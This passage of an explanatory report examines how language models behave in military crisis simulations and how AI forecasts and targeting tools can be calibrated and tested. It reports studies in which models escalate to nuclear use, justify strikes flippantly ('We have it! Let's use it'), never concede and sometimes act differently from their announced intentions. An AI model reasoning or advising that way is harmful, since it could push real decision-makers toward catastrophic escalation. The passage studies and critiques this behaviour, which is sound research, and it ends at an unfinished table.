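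In the neutral scenario, GPT-4-Base launched about 20 nuclear attacks per game on average, GPT-3.5 launched about one, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. GPT-4-Base's justification for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it" after a statement that many countries have nuclear weapons.

A positive score does not mean that a nation was mostly hostile, because one peaceful gesture and one act of posturing add up to +2. Ten games are too few to rule out rare disasters. A model that used nuclear weapons in one game out of ten on average would have a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten games without using them.

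In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested seven models with short questions instead of long games. They wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country rejects a border treaty and must either accept the existing border or quickly send troops into the disputed area. Swapping different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

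Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the only choice was between force and no force, the first three recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. If this difference carried over into role-play, a model might play China more cautiously than it would play the United States in the same position. The benchmark cannot show whether that would be realistic, because its questions are about what a country should do, and Jensen and colleagues stress that these questions have no objectively correct answers.

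In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

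At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and 16 games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents raised an already extreme choice to the highest level of escalation. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, but none did.

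GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. A staff that had tested the model only in crises without deadlines would have thought it restrained. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since widened the tests beyond escalation to cover proliferation and arms control. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English and asks whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, could make models more restrained. Jensen and colleagues also tested only in English. The language of testing matters when a model plays an adversary whose leaders argue and write in another language.

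### Do they give the same answer twice?

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list of options. They described a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan and asked for a recommendation to the American president. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each produced 20 answers to the same prompt, and the researchers repeated this 20 times.

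A program compared every pair of answers and scored their difference in meaning from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. To calibrate the scale, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. The researchers treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differed in content.

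All five models gave answers that differed by more than rewording could explain. One GPT-4 answer advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops. Another advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannon against Chinese militia boats. That pair scored 0.73, although both answers also advised turning to the United Nations.

Lowering the temperature reduced the differences but did not remove them. Shrivastava and colleagues then set it to zero, so that each prompt always produced the same answer, and reworded the prompt in 20 ways that kept its meaning. The answers still varied more than texts with the same meaning should. Replacing the country names with colours made no significant difference to most models' consistency.

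Some variation is useful in a model that plays the enemy. A real commander might also hesitate between two moves, and a model that always chose the same one would hide this uncertainty. But variation caused by the planner's choice of synonyms is unrelated to the enemy. For example, two staff officers could receive different forecasts of the same opponent because one wrote "vessels" and the other wrote "ships".

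These results cover one crisis, and four of the five models came from OpenAI. The score measures how similar two answers are, so it cannot be used to judge which gave better advice.

### Do they predict the real opponent?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest comparison of language models with people. The researchers recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic work on security and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a simulated crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, the players set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they chose a response after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia.

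GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game separately, with one model writing a whole team's discussion and decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up and compared how often the models and the experts chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, the oldest model, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

Finding no significant difference between a model and the experts is fairly weak evidence that they match. If half of 48 teams choose an action, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the model could differ noticeably from the experts without the test detecting it.

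The results were mixed, although Payne summarises this work as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive than people. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the new weapon for automated targeting. With longer simulated discussions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it.

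Another test is more worrying for anyone who wants a model to imitate a particular opponent. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, then as an aggressive sociopath. No model's choices differed significantly between the two descriptions. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt demanded debate, which the paper calls a "farcical harmony". A real leadership may be split between people who want war and people who fear it, and a model that leaves out this disagreement could miss an outcome that depends on who wins the argument.

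The study compared models with experts, not all of them American. Both groups played American officials, and a script supplied China's response, so the study contains no evidence on how well a model plays China.

Payne's games included forecasts of an opponent's moves. In games without deadlines, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's move by an average of 85 points on a ladder whose top rung is 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. In games with deadlines, some forecasts were badly wrong. On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude expected GPT-5.2 to stage a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Every opponent was another language model, so these results measure how well models predict one another.

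| Study | Models | Amount of testing | What the answers were compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 10 games per model and scenario | A scale of escalation |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 3 | 80 games per set-up | Experts playing the American side |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | 5 | 20 sets of 20 answers per model in each experiment | The same model's other answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | 7 | 66,473 questions | Other models, and answers for other countries |
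| Payne | 3 | 21 games | A ladder of escalation, and other models' moves |

None of the five studies compares a model's choices with what a real adversary later did. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to explore theories of international relations, and says its main aim is not to claim that the models mirror human decision-makers or states.

Payne's models used nuclear weapons in almost every game. As a rough comparison, no great-power crisis since 1945 has led to their use. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained human leaders. He also says that eighty years may be too short a record and that the taboo against nuclear weapons could break under enough pressure. That may be true, but anyone who treated these frequencies as forecasts would have been wrong about every such crisis so far.

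### Prompts, menus and rules

One objection to these experiments is that their results mostly reflect their design. Researchers decide which goals the nations have, which actions are available and what counts as winning, and any of these choices could push a model towards war.

There is good evidence that the options a model is given affect which one it chooses. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was no force, but mostly chose to threaten force when that was also an option. In questions about intervening abroad, all seven models chose the strongest option less often when they had a moderate one. A planner who omits threats from the options could therefore get a forecast of invasion from a model that would otherwise have forecast a threat.

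Instructions can also have unexpected effects. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding the priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, but did not have this effect on GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

Rivera and colleagues accept much of the objection. They write that their prompts probably affected the results and that they did too little testing without conflicting national goals. But they argue that armed forces would also give a model goals and historical background, so the experiment resembles likely use in that respect. They also suggest, but have not tested, that models may have learned to escalate from academic writing on international relations, which focuses more on how conflicts grow than on how they end. If so, the models' choices partly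 reflect what scholars find interesting, and better prompts might not correct this.

Payne's menu gave the models plenty of peaceful options, so the rules are a more likely explanation for why they made no concessions. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a side won outright once it had gained enough. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that restraint lost territory. None of the victory conditions counted casualties. In some scenarios, a player was also told that the opportunity might not come again.

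Payne responds to the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He argues that a recognisable setting lets them use relevant knowledge, and that Cold War cues should have made them cautious if those cues had determined the outcome. Each model played both the cautious president and the risk-taking premier, and kept its own style in both roles. The three models also behaved very differently when given the same descriptions.

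These replies show that the prompt did not determine everything. But the scoring rule could still have produced behaviour that all three models shared, such as refusing to concede. A researcher could test this by running the same games with a rule that rewards a settlement, or one that ends the game in defeat for both sides after any nuclear strike.

Payne's defence also creates a problem for using the method to forecast. If a model's own style outweighs the description of the leader it is playing, the results are not just a product of the description, but the model is not really playing that leader either. A staff that chose Claude instead of GPT-5.2 to play the premier would see the premier behave differently. Running several models would at least reveal such differences, but agreement among the models would not prove them right, because they may have learned from much the same texts.

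Shrivastava and colleagues avoid the problem of menus by having models answer in free form, but they measure only how consistent the answers are. Researchers could use the same method to test for escalation by having judges rate each answer without knowing which model wrote it.

### What a validation study would need

To validate a simulated opponent, researchers would have to compare its choices with those of the real one. They could start with past crises, but only those whose outcomes were not in the model's training data. A model trained on hundreds of accounts of the Cuban missile crisis can repeat what Khrushchev did without being able to predict what an opponent would do in a new crisis. Changing the names may not help, since a model could identify the crisis from the order of events. Suitable crises would be those that happened after the model's training ended, or that were recorded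 only in files still secret at that time. The researchers should also ask the model to name each crisis, and discard the case if it can.

Researchers could instead register forecasts before the event, recording the model version, the full prompt, the temperature, the number of runs, the possible outcomes and the period covered, and leaving the record with somebody else. Otherwise, a team with 20 versions of a prompt could wait and publish the one whose forecast turned out right. After the event, people who had not seen the forecast would decide which of the listed outcomes had occurred.

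The forecasts would also need baselines to outperform. These could include a simple rule that the opponent will do what it did last time, the judgment of analysts who specialise in that country, and forecasts from the same model with the opponent's identity removed. If the model does equally well when it isn't told whether it is playing China or Brazil, its forecasts may still be useful, but they are probably based on general ideas about how states behave rather than knowledge of the adversary.

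Major crises are too rare to provide many test cases. Suppose a model has to choose between two possible responses and gets 13 out of 20 right. Tossing a coin would do at least as well 13 per cent of the time. With 65 right out of 100, this falls to about 0.2 per cent. Researchers could collect a hundred cases by using smaller, more frequent events, such as how a coastguard reacts when a foreign ship enters disputed waters. Repeated failure on these cases would be a strong reason not to trust the model to predict a decision to start a war, though success would not show that it can.

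Wargames could provide a partial test in the meantime. Specialists on China could play Beijing in Lamparth and colleagues' game, and models could play the same role separately. Jensen and colleagues similarly suggest giving their questions to scholars and foreign policy professionals. These comparisons would show whether a model can replace specialists in an exercise, though the specialists may misjudge Beijing too.

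Any result would apply only to the version tested. Payne expected newer versions to replace all three of his models soon, and he did not know whether they would behave the same way. A model can also be removed from a tool for reasons unrelated to its performance, as the Pentagon's dispute over Claude showed. After such a change, the simulated enemy commander might start making different decisions while the map and menus stayed the same.

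## What a stated probability is worth

Warning models, simulated opponents and image classifiers all produce percentages. A commander can take these at face value only if they are well calibrated, and checking calibration requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations don't track their own accuracy.

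### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

If a tool gives a 90 per cent chance of an attack on each of ten occasions and six attacks follow, the tool is overconfident. Analysts can show this on a reliability diagram, which has stated probability along the bottom and the share of events that occurred up the side. They group the forecasts by stated probability and plot one point for each group. A perfectly calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. This tool's single point, at 90 per cent along and 60 per cent up, is well below it.

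The Brier score measures forecast error as a single number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Each of the six attacks contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the four quiet occasions contributes 0.9², or 0.81, so the tool's score is 0.33. It would have scored 0.24 if it had given 60 per cent every time. The tool did worse than a forecaster with no information who answers 50 per cent every time, which always scores 0.25.

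A tool that gives a 60 per cent chance of attack on each of ten nights is well calibrated if attacks happen on six of them, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which nights to double the guard. That requires discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The table compares four tools over the same ten nights and six attacks.

| Stated probabilities | Attacks that followed | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
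|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten occasions | 6 of 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 4 of 5, and 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 60% on six, 40% on four | 6 of 6, and 0 of 4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a standard formula that separates the two qualities:

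Brier score = ō(1 − ō) − D + C

The term ō is the share of all the forecast events that occurred, so ō(1 − ō) is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for every tool in the table. To calculate D and C, an analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability. The discrimination D is the squared gap between each group's share of attacks and ō, averaged over all the forecasts. The calibration error C is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its share of attacks, averaged the same way.

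The tool that gives 60 and 40 per cent has the best score in the table and the worst calibration. An attack always followed a forecast of 60 per cent and never followed one of 40 per cent. An officer who knew this record could have predicted every attack, but one who took the 60 per cent literally might have left the base unguarded.

### When the error changes a decision

A miscalibrated probability does harm when it leads to a different action than a calibrated one would. Suppose diverting forces to protect a depot means a loss of 3 units, in fuel, risk and missions not flown, and an attack on the unguarded depot means a loss of 4. If the diverted forces would prevent all the damage, diverting them is worthwhile when the probability of attack is above 75 per cent, because 4 times the probability is then more than 3. In general, the threshold is the loss from taking the precaution divided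 by the loss it prevents.

The tool's 90 per cent implies an expected loss of 3.6 from staying put, so the commander sends the forces. The true probability of 60 per cent implies an expected loss of 2.4, which does not justify the move. Each such diversion wastes 0.6 units on average. An underconfident tool can do the same damage by giving 60 per cent when the true probability is 90, because the commander then keeps the forces where they are.

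If an attack would cause a loss of 40 units instead of 4, the threshold falls to 7.5 per cent. The commander should then send the forces at either 60 or 90 per cent, so the tool's overconfidence doesn't affect this decision. The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works. If the diverted forces would prevent only 80 per cent of the original loss of 4, the threshold rises to about 94 per cent, and even a true probability of 90 per cent would not justify moving them.

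The Brier score doesn't include these losses. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that the score treats overprediction and underprediction as equally bad, although missing a big event usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose there is one attack in 100 days. One tool gives a probability of 0 per cent every day, while another gives 20 per cent on ten days, including the day of the attack, and 0 per cent on the rest. Both score exactly 0.01. If each day of guarding counts as a loss of 3 units and an unguarded attack as a loss of 100, a commander who guards on the second tool's ten warning days loses 30 units, while one who follows the first tool loses 100.

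### How well people judge probabilities

An imperfectly calibrated tool is still worth using if it does better than the people who would otherwise make the estimate. The evidence on how well those people do is conflicting.

Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit, written between March 2005 and December 2011. Each forecast had a probability from 0/10 to 10/10, and subject experts later established what had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074. Ninety-four per cent of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50 per cent, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. The main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy makers.

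These figures leave out about 20 per cent of the numeric forecasts, mostly because the events were too loosely defined to tell whether they had happened. Mandel and Barnes recalculated the score with rough values for those cases and got 0.090, which is still very good.

Tetlock and Mellers, who led a team that won a large US government forecasting tournament, doubt that the questions were hard. More than half the forecasts had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which means that the analysts were nearly certain and right. Experts rated the difficulty after the outcomes were known, when events tend to look more predictable. Brier scores from different studies are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others, just as the weather is easier to forecast in Phoenix than in St. Louis. The follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, answers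 part of this criticism. They could score 2,013 of its 3,622 forecasts, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. They found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias in a much larger group. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, most of them officers or civil servants on advanced courses at four military colleges. They made 63,130 judgments about whether statements were true, such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined". Statements they rated 90 per cent likely to be true were true 57 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as for the tool in the example. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

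Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything. Statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. 96 per cent of them would have improved their scores by being less certain every time.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement the survey put to them. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. A staff that asks only "Will they attack in the north?" may therefore get too high a figure. A simple check is to ask for the chances of a northern attack, a southern attack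 and no attack, and to make them add up to 100.

Some of the officials first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. Their scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't done the reading (lower is better). The improvement came almost entirely from more cautious estimates, and they still scored worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent every time.

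The different conditions probably explain much of the conflict between the two studies. The Canadian analysts wrote reports on subjects they followed for a living, and they were accountable for the results. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions from intuition. Most of the questions were about facts, but the officials were at least as overconfident on those about the future. An officer with ten minutes to judge an alert may be in a situation closer to that of Friedman's officials than to that of the Canadian analysts. Neither study tested how people judge probabilities when they can see a tool's estimate.

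### AI forecasters in 2026

AI forecasting systems have improved quickly on public questions. Most use language models to search for news, look up how often similar events have happened, and combine several estimates into one probability. The usual human standard for comparison is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. The questions come from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and regularly updated data such as share prices and conflict records. In late 2025 superforecasters still led the best language model by 0.017 Brier points, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on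 ForecastBench* that it could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best systems, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute concedes that its own estimate becomes less reliable with time.

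The market questions raise a bigger problem for military use. For each of these questions, ForecastBench shows all forecasters, including the superforecasters, a recent market price or crowd forecast, and copying that number is a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None was clearly better once the analysis allowed for the number of entries tested. On the benchmark's index, where a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 50, its own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. The best systems do their own research and might do better than these basic models when there is no price.

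In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points on the platform's scoring scale, a difference small enough to be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals in the 2026 comparison still finished above every bot.

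On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat hundreds of entrants, though not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches but agrees that AI forecasters are now close to human performance.

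### Public questions and military ones

The cup's questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. A headquarters might ask, "If we move our artillery north, will the enemy's 4th Brigade cross the river before Thursday?" Good results on the cup's questions are only weak evidence that a forecaster would do well on this one.

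No prediction market gives a price for the brigade's crossing, and little of the useful information is public. One strength of AI forecasters is how much they can read. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Reading more helps less when the brigade's commander is hiding his preparations and planting false signs.

The question is also conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article. Newer systems may have improved, but nobody has yet published a good measurement. Causal questions are harder still. A commander usually moves artillery north when the north already looks dangerous, so past moves and past attacks would be correlated even if moving the guns had no effect on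 the enemy. The institute's researchers are studying this with a strategy game, Freeciv, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Military wargames could serve the same purpose.

Someone must also be able to tell whether the forecast came true. Metaculus writes detailed rules for settling each question, but a headquarters staff may never agree on whether a crossing by two companies and a bridging unit counts as the brigade crossing.

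The time scales also differ. The cup's questions run for up to four months, while a battalion may need an estimate for tonight and a defence ministry may need one for the next five years. Governments are interested anyway. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports that Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government, but does not describe the work.

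### Confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions

An image classifier usually attaches a confidence score to each object it labels. It first calculates a raw score for every possible label. It then turns these scores into percentages that add up to 100, usually by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Raw scores of 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "launcher" become 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent.

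This calculation doesn't use any record of how often the program has been right in the place where it is working. Developers can check the percentages against pictures whose contents they know, but the result holds only for similar pictures. A classifier might correctly identify 900 of every 1,000 objects that it scores at 90 per cent over desert, but only 600 of every 1,000 over snow. The program also has to divide 100 per cent among tank, truck and launcher even when the object is a combine harvester, and it may give "tank" most of the total.

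A classifier's scores can become wrong when the proportion of launchers changes, even if every vehicle looks the same as before. If a score of 90 per cent is accurate where half the vehicles are launchers, a picture with that score moves the odds there from even to 9 to 1. In a district where only one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same picture makes them even. The chance that the vehicle is a launcher is then 50 per cent, though the classifier still gives it a score of 90. A programmer who knows the new proportion can correct the score with this arithmetic. Snow or a new camouflage pattern is harder to correct for, because somebody has to collect and label new pictures first.

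Users can get a confidence figure from a language model by using software to read the probability the model assigned to each word, or by asking the model to write a percentage. A word's probability measures how likely the model is to write that word, which is different from how likely the statement is to be true. If the model splits its probability between "attack" and "assault", each word gets a lower probability even though the forecast is the same. A written "90 per cent" is also generated text, and it may not even match how often the model gives the same answer when asked again.

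Either figure could be well calibrated, but only a comparison with outcomes can show whether it is. The comparison also has to use forecasts similar to those the system will make in practice. A bot's excellent record on elections and oil prices may not carry over to forecasts based on patrol reports, because the change in subject and source material is a distribution shift.

### What recalibration can mend

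Recalibration replaces a tool's stated probabilities with ones that fit its record. In the simplest version, if events given 90 per cent have happened 60 per cent of the time, the software displays 60 instead. Mandel and Barnes used a smoother method:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the original probability, t is the corrected one, and a is a number the analyst chooses to fit past results. If a is above 1, the formula pushes probabilities towards 0 or 100 per cent, which corrects underconfidence. If a is below 1, it pulls them towards 50 per cent.

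For the Canadian forecasts the best value was 2.2, which turns 75 per cent into about 92. The typical distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The commander in the depot example would be undecided at 75 per cent, but at 92 per cent sending the forces would clearly be the better choice. Mandel and Barnes chose this value using the same forecasts they then corrected, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller. They also tested a version that used only the unit's existing scale. It came almost as close to perfect calibration, but it would be risky to give to a commander because it turned every 9 out of 10 into certainty.

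A correction should be used only for the source it was derived from. The Canadian correction would raise the 90 per cent estimates of Friedman's officials to about 99, when the right figure was 57. Correcting only one forecaster can also distort a comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had matched human forecasters, describes a language model that beat a human crowd only after a form of recalibration called Platt scaling, which nobody had applied to the crowd.

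Recalibration of this kind can't improve discrimination, because it keeps the forecasts in the same order. The tool that gave 90 per cent on all ten occasions would give 60 on all ten, and its Brier score would fall from 0.33 to 0.24, but it still couldn't distinguish the attacks from the quiet occasions. The tool that gave 60 and 40 per cent would improve to a perfect score, because it had already separated them.

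A correction can also become wrong when conditions change. If a unit learns over snow that the classifier is right only 60 per cent of the time when it states 90, it will underrate the classifier when it returns to the desert. Each new set of conditions needs its own checked cases, and estimating a true rate of about 60 per cent to within 5 points either way takes roughly 370 of them. Analysts might check that many vehicle detections in a few days, but invasions are too rare to ever provide that many cases.

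### Too few outcomes to check a tool

The ten forecasts at the beginning show that the tool was overconfident, because if its 90 per cent had been accurate, six or fewer attacks would have followed only about 1 per cent of the time. But ten forecasts are too few to tell the commander whether the true rate is above 75 per cent, because a true rate of 80 per cent would produce six or fewer attacks about 12 per cent of the time.

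Probabilities of rare events are much harder to check. One tool might put the chance of a major surprise attack at 1 per cent a month, and another at 0.2 per cent. The chance of ten years without an attack would be 30 per cent if the first estimate were right and 79 per cent if the second were, so a decade without one is only weak evidence for the lower figure. If one attack did occur in those 120 months, both tools would have nearly the same Brier score, about 0.0083.

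The difference between the two tools' estimates could still decide what a commander should do. If a monthly precaution means a loss of 3 units and a surprise attack would mean a loss of 600, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of an attack that month is above 0.5 per cent. One tool's estimates would justify the precaution every month, and the other's never would. The commander is unlikely to live long enough to see a record that could show which tool is right.

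A related difficulty is that a single outcome can't show how close an event came to happening. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If none occurs by then, a forecaster who gave a high probability gets a bad score, even though ships may have come within seconds of firing and the clash may follow a month later.

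Many forecasts can also fail for the same reason, which leaves fewer independent tests than forecasts. Astral Codex Ten discusses this problem in forecasts of AI progress, which both people and AI systems have repeatedly set too low. Some experts think these errors should count as one big mistake because all AI abilities tend to advance together. Likewise, a tool that misjudges an enemy's willingness to fight could get 30 districts wrong in the same week, and those 30 results would be little evidence of how it would do against another enemy.

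### Words and colours in place of numbers

Even a well-calibrated probability is of little use if the commander never sees it. In 1961, US military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 per cent chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The general responsible for the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

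Overconfidence is also harder to detect when forecasts use words instead of numbers. In part of Friedman's study, officials answered with standard intelligence terms instead of percentages. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 per cent of the time. Someone who writes "likely" can claim afterwards to have meant 55 per cent or 85, and in the depot example those figures lead to opposite decisions. The Canadian unit avoided this by attaching a number to each of its terms, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain".

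A coloured map hides the number in a similar way. Software might paint a district red if the chance of attack is above 50 per cent, amber from 20 to 50, and green below 20. A district at 51 per cent then looks the same as one at 95 but different from one at 49. A commander who needs a 75 per cent chance before diverting forces can't tell which red districts qualify. A convoy leader for whom an extra escort is worthwhile above 7.5 per cent may go without it in a green district where the chance is 15 per cent.

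Whoever chose the colour boundaries has therefore set a threshold for action without knowing the consequences of any particular decision. Printing the percentage in each district would let both officers apply their own thresholds. Printing the number of past cases behind each figure would also help, since 60 per cent based on six attacks in ten cases is much less certain than 60 per cent based on 600 in 1,000.

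## How the tools are tested before and after they are fielded

Besides checking a tool's probabilities against outcomes, testers have to find out whether its recommendations are correct, whether staff can use them under pressure, and whether the tool still works after the enemy or the software changes. They do this in stages because different kinds of test measure different things. For example, if a tool finds missile launchers in drone pictures and recommends a unit to strike each one, testers might start with a cheap test on stored pictures and later run an expensive one with troops.

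### From stored pictures to real operations

Developers test the components first. For an image-recognition model, they set aside some labelled pictures (held-out data) before training, then count how often the model labels them correctly. This gives the error rate for similar pictures. Developers can accidentally inflate the score by splitting pictures from one flight between training and testing. If a drone took ten pictures of one launcher and seven went into training, the model may label the other three correctly because it recognises the field behind the launcher. Setting aside whole flights instead of single pictures avoids this.

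In simulation, testers run the complete tool through thousands of situations, including some that are too rare or dangerous to stage. They can delay reports, remove a sensor or add decoys, one change at a time, to find where the recommendations start to go wrong. The results depend on the simulator's accuracy. If it contains the wrong kill probabilities, a tool that uses the same wrong figures will score very well.

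Exercises such as the Air Force's DASH trials test the tools with the people who use them. They can show that officers misread a symbol, or that officers need four minutes to check a recommendation when a new one arrives every minute. But exercises are expensive, so they are repeated only a few times, and the developers are often in the room to help.

In operational testing, ordinary troops use the finished version in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange, ideally against people trying to defeat it. This checks whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a Washington watchdog group. The launcher-finder might meet a specification of 95 per cent on clear pictures and still be useless to a brigade whose drones send blurred ones.

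Monitoring a tool in use covers real conditions, but the record of outcomes has gaps. Suppose the tool flags 100 objects as launchers and aircraft attack 40 of them. Damage assessment may establish how many of the 40 were launchers, but it provides no information about the other 60 or about launchers the tool missed. Staff probably attacked the ones they were surest of, so the 40 may not be representative of the 100. A unit can fill part of the gap by having analysts check a random sample of all the pictures, including those in which the tool flagged nothing.

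### Five good steps and one poor chain

To make one recommendation, the tool has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, fix its position, choose a suitable weapon and find a unit able to fire it. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all five will be right about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). Nearly one recommendation in four would contain an error, even though every component passed its own test at 95 per cent. For the whole chain to reach 95 per cent, each step would have to be right about 99 per cent of the time.

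The errors may not be independent. If all five steps fail on the same snowy pictures, the chain is right 95 per cent of the time, and if no two errors coincide, it is right 75 per cent of the time. So 77 per cent is close to the worst case, provided that each step works as well inside the chain as it did alone. Testers have to run the whole chain to check this, because a weapon-matching program that scored 95 per cent with exact positions may do worse when the previous step supplies a position with a margin of error of 200 metres.

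### What 300 successes can prove

If a tool completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. A tool with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of completing all 300 without a failure. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit.

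| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Faulty outputs per 1,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
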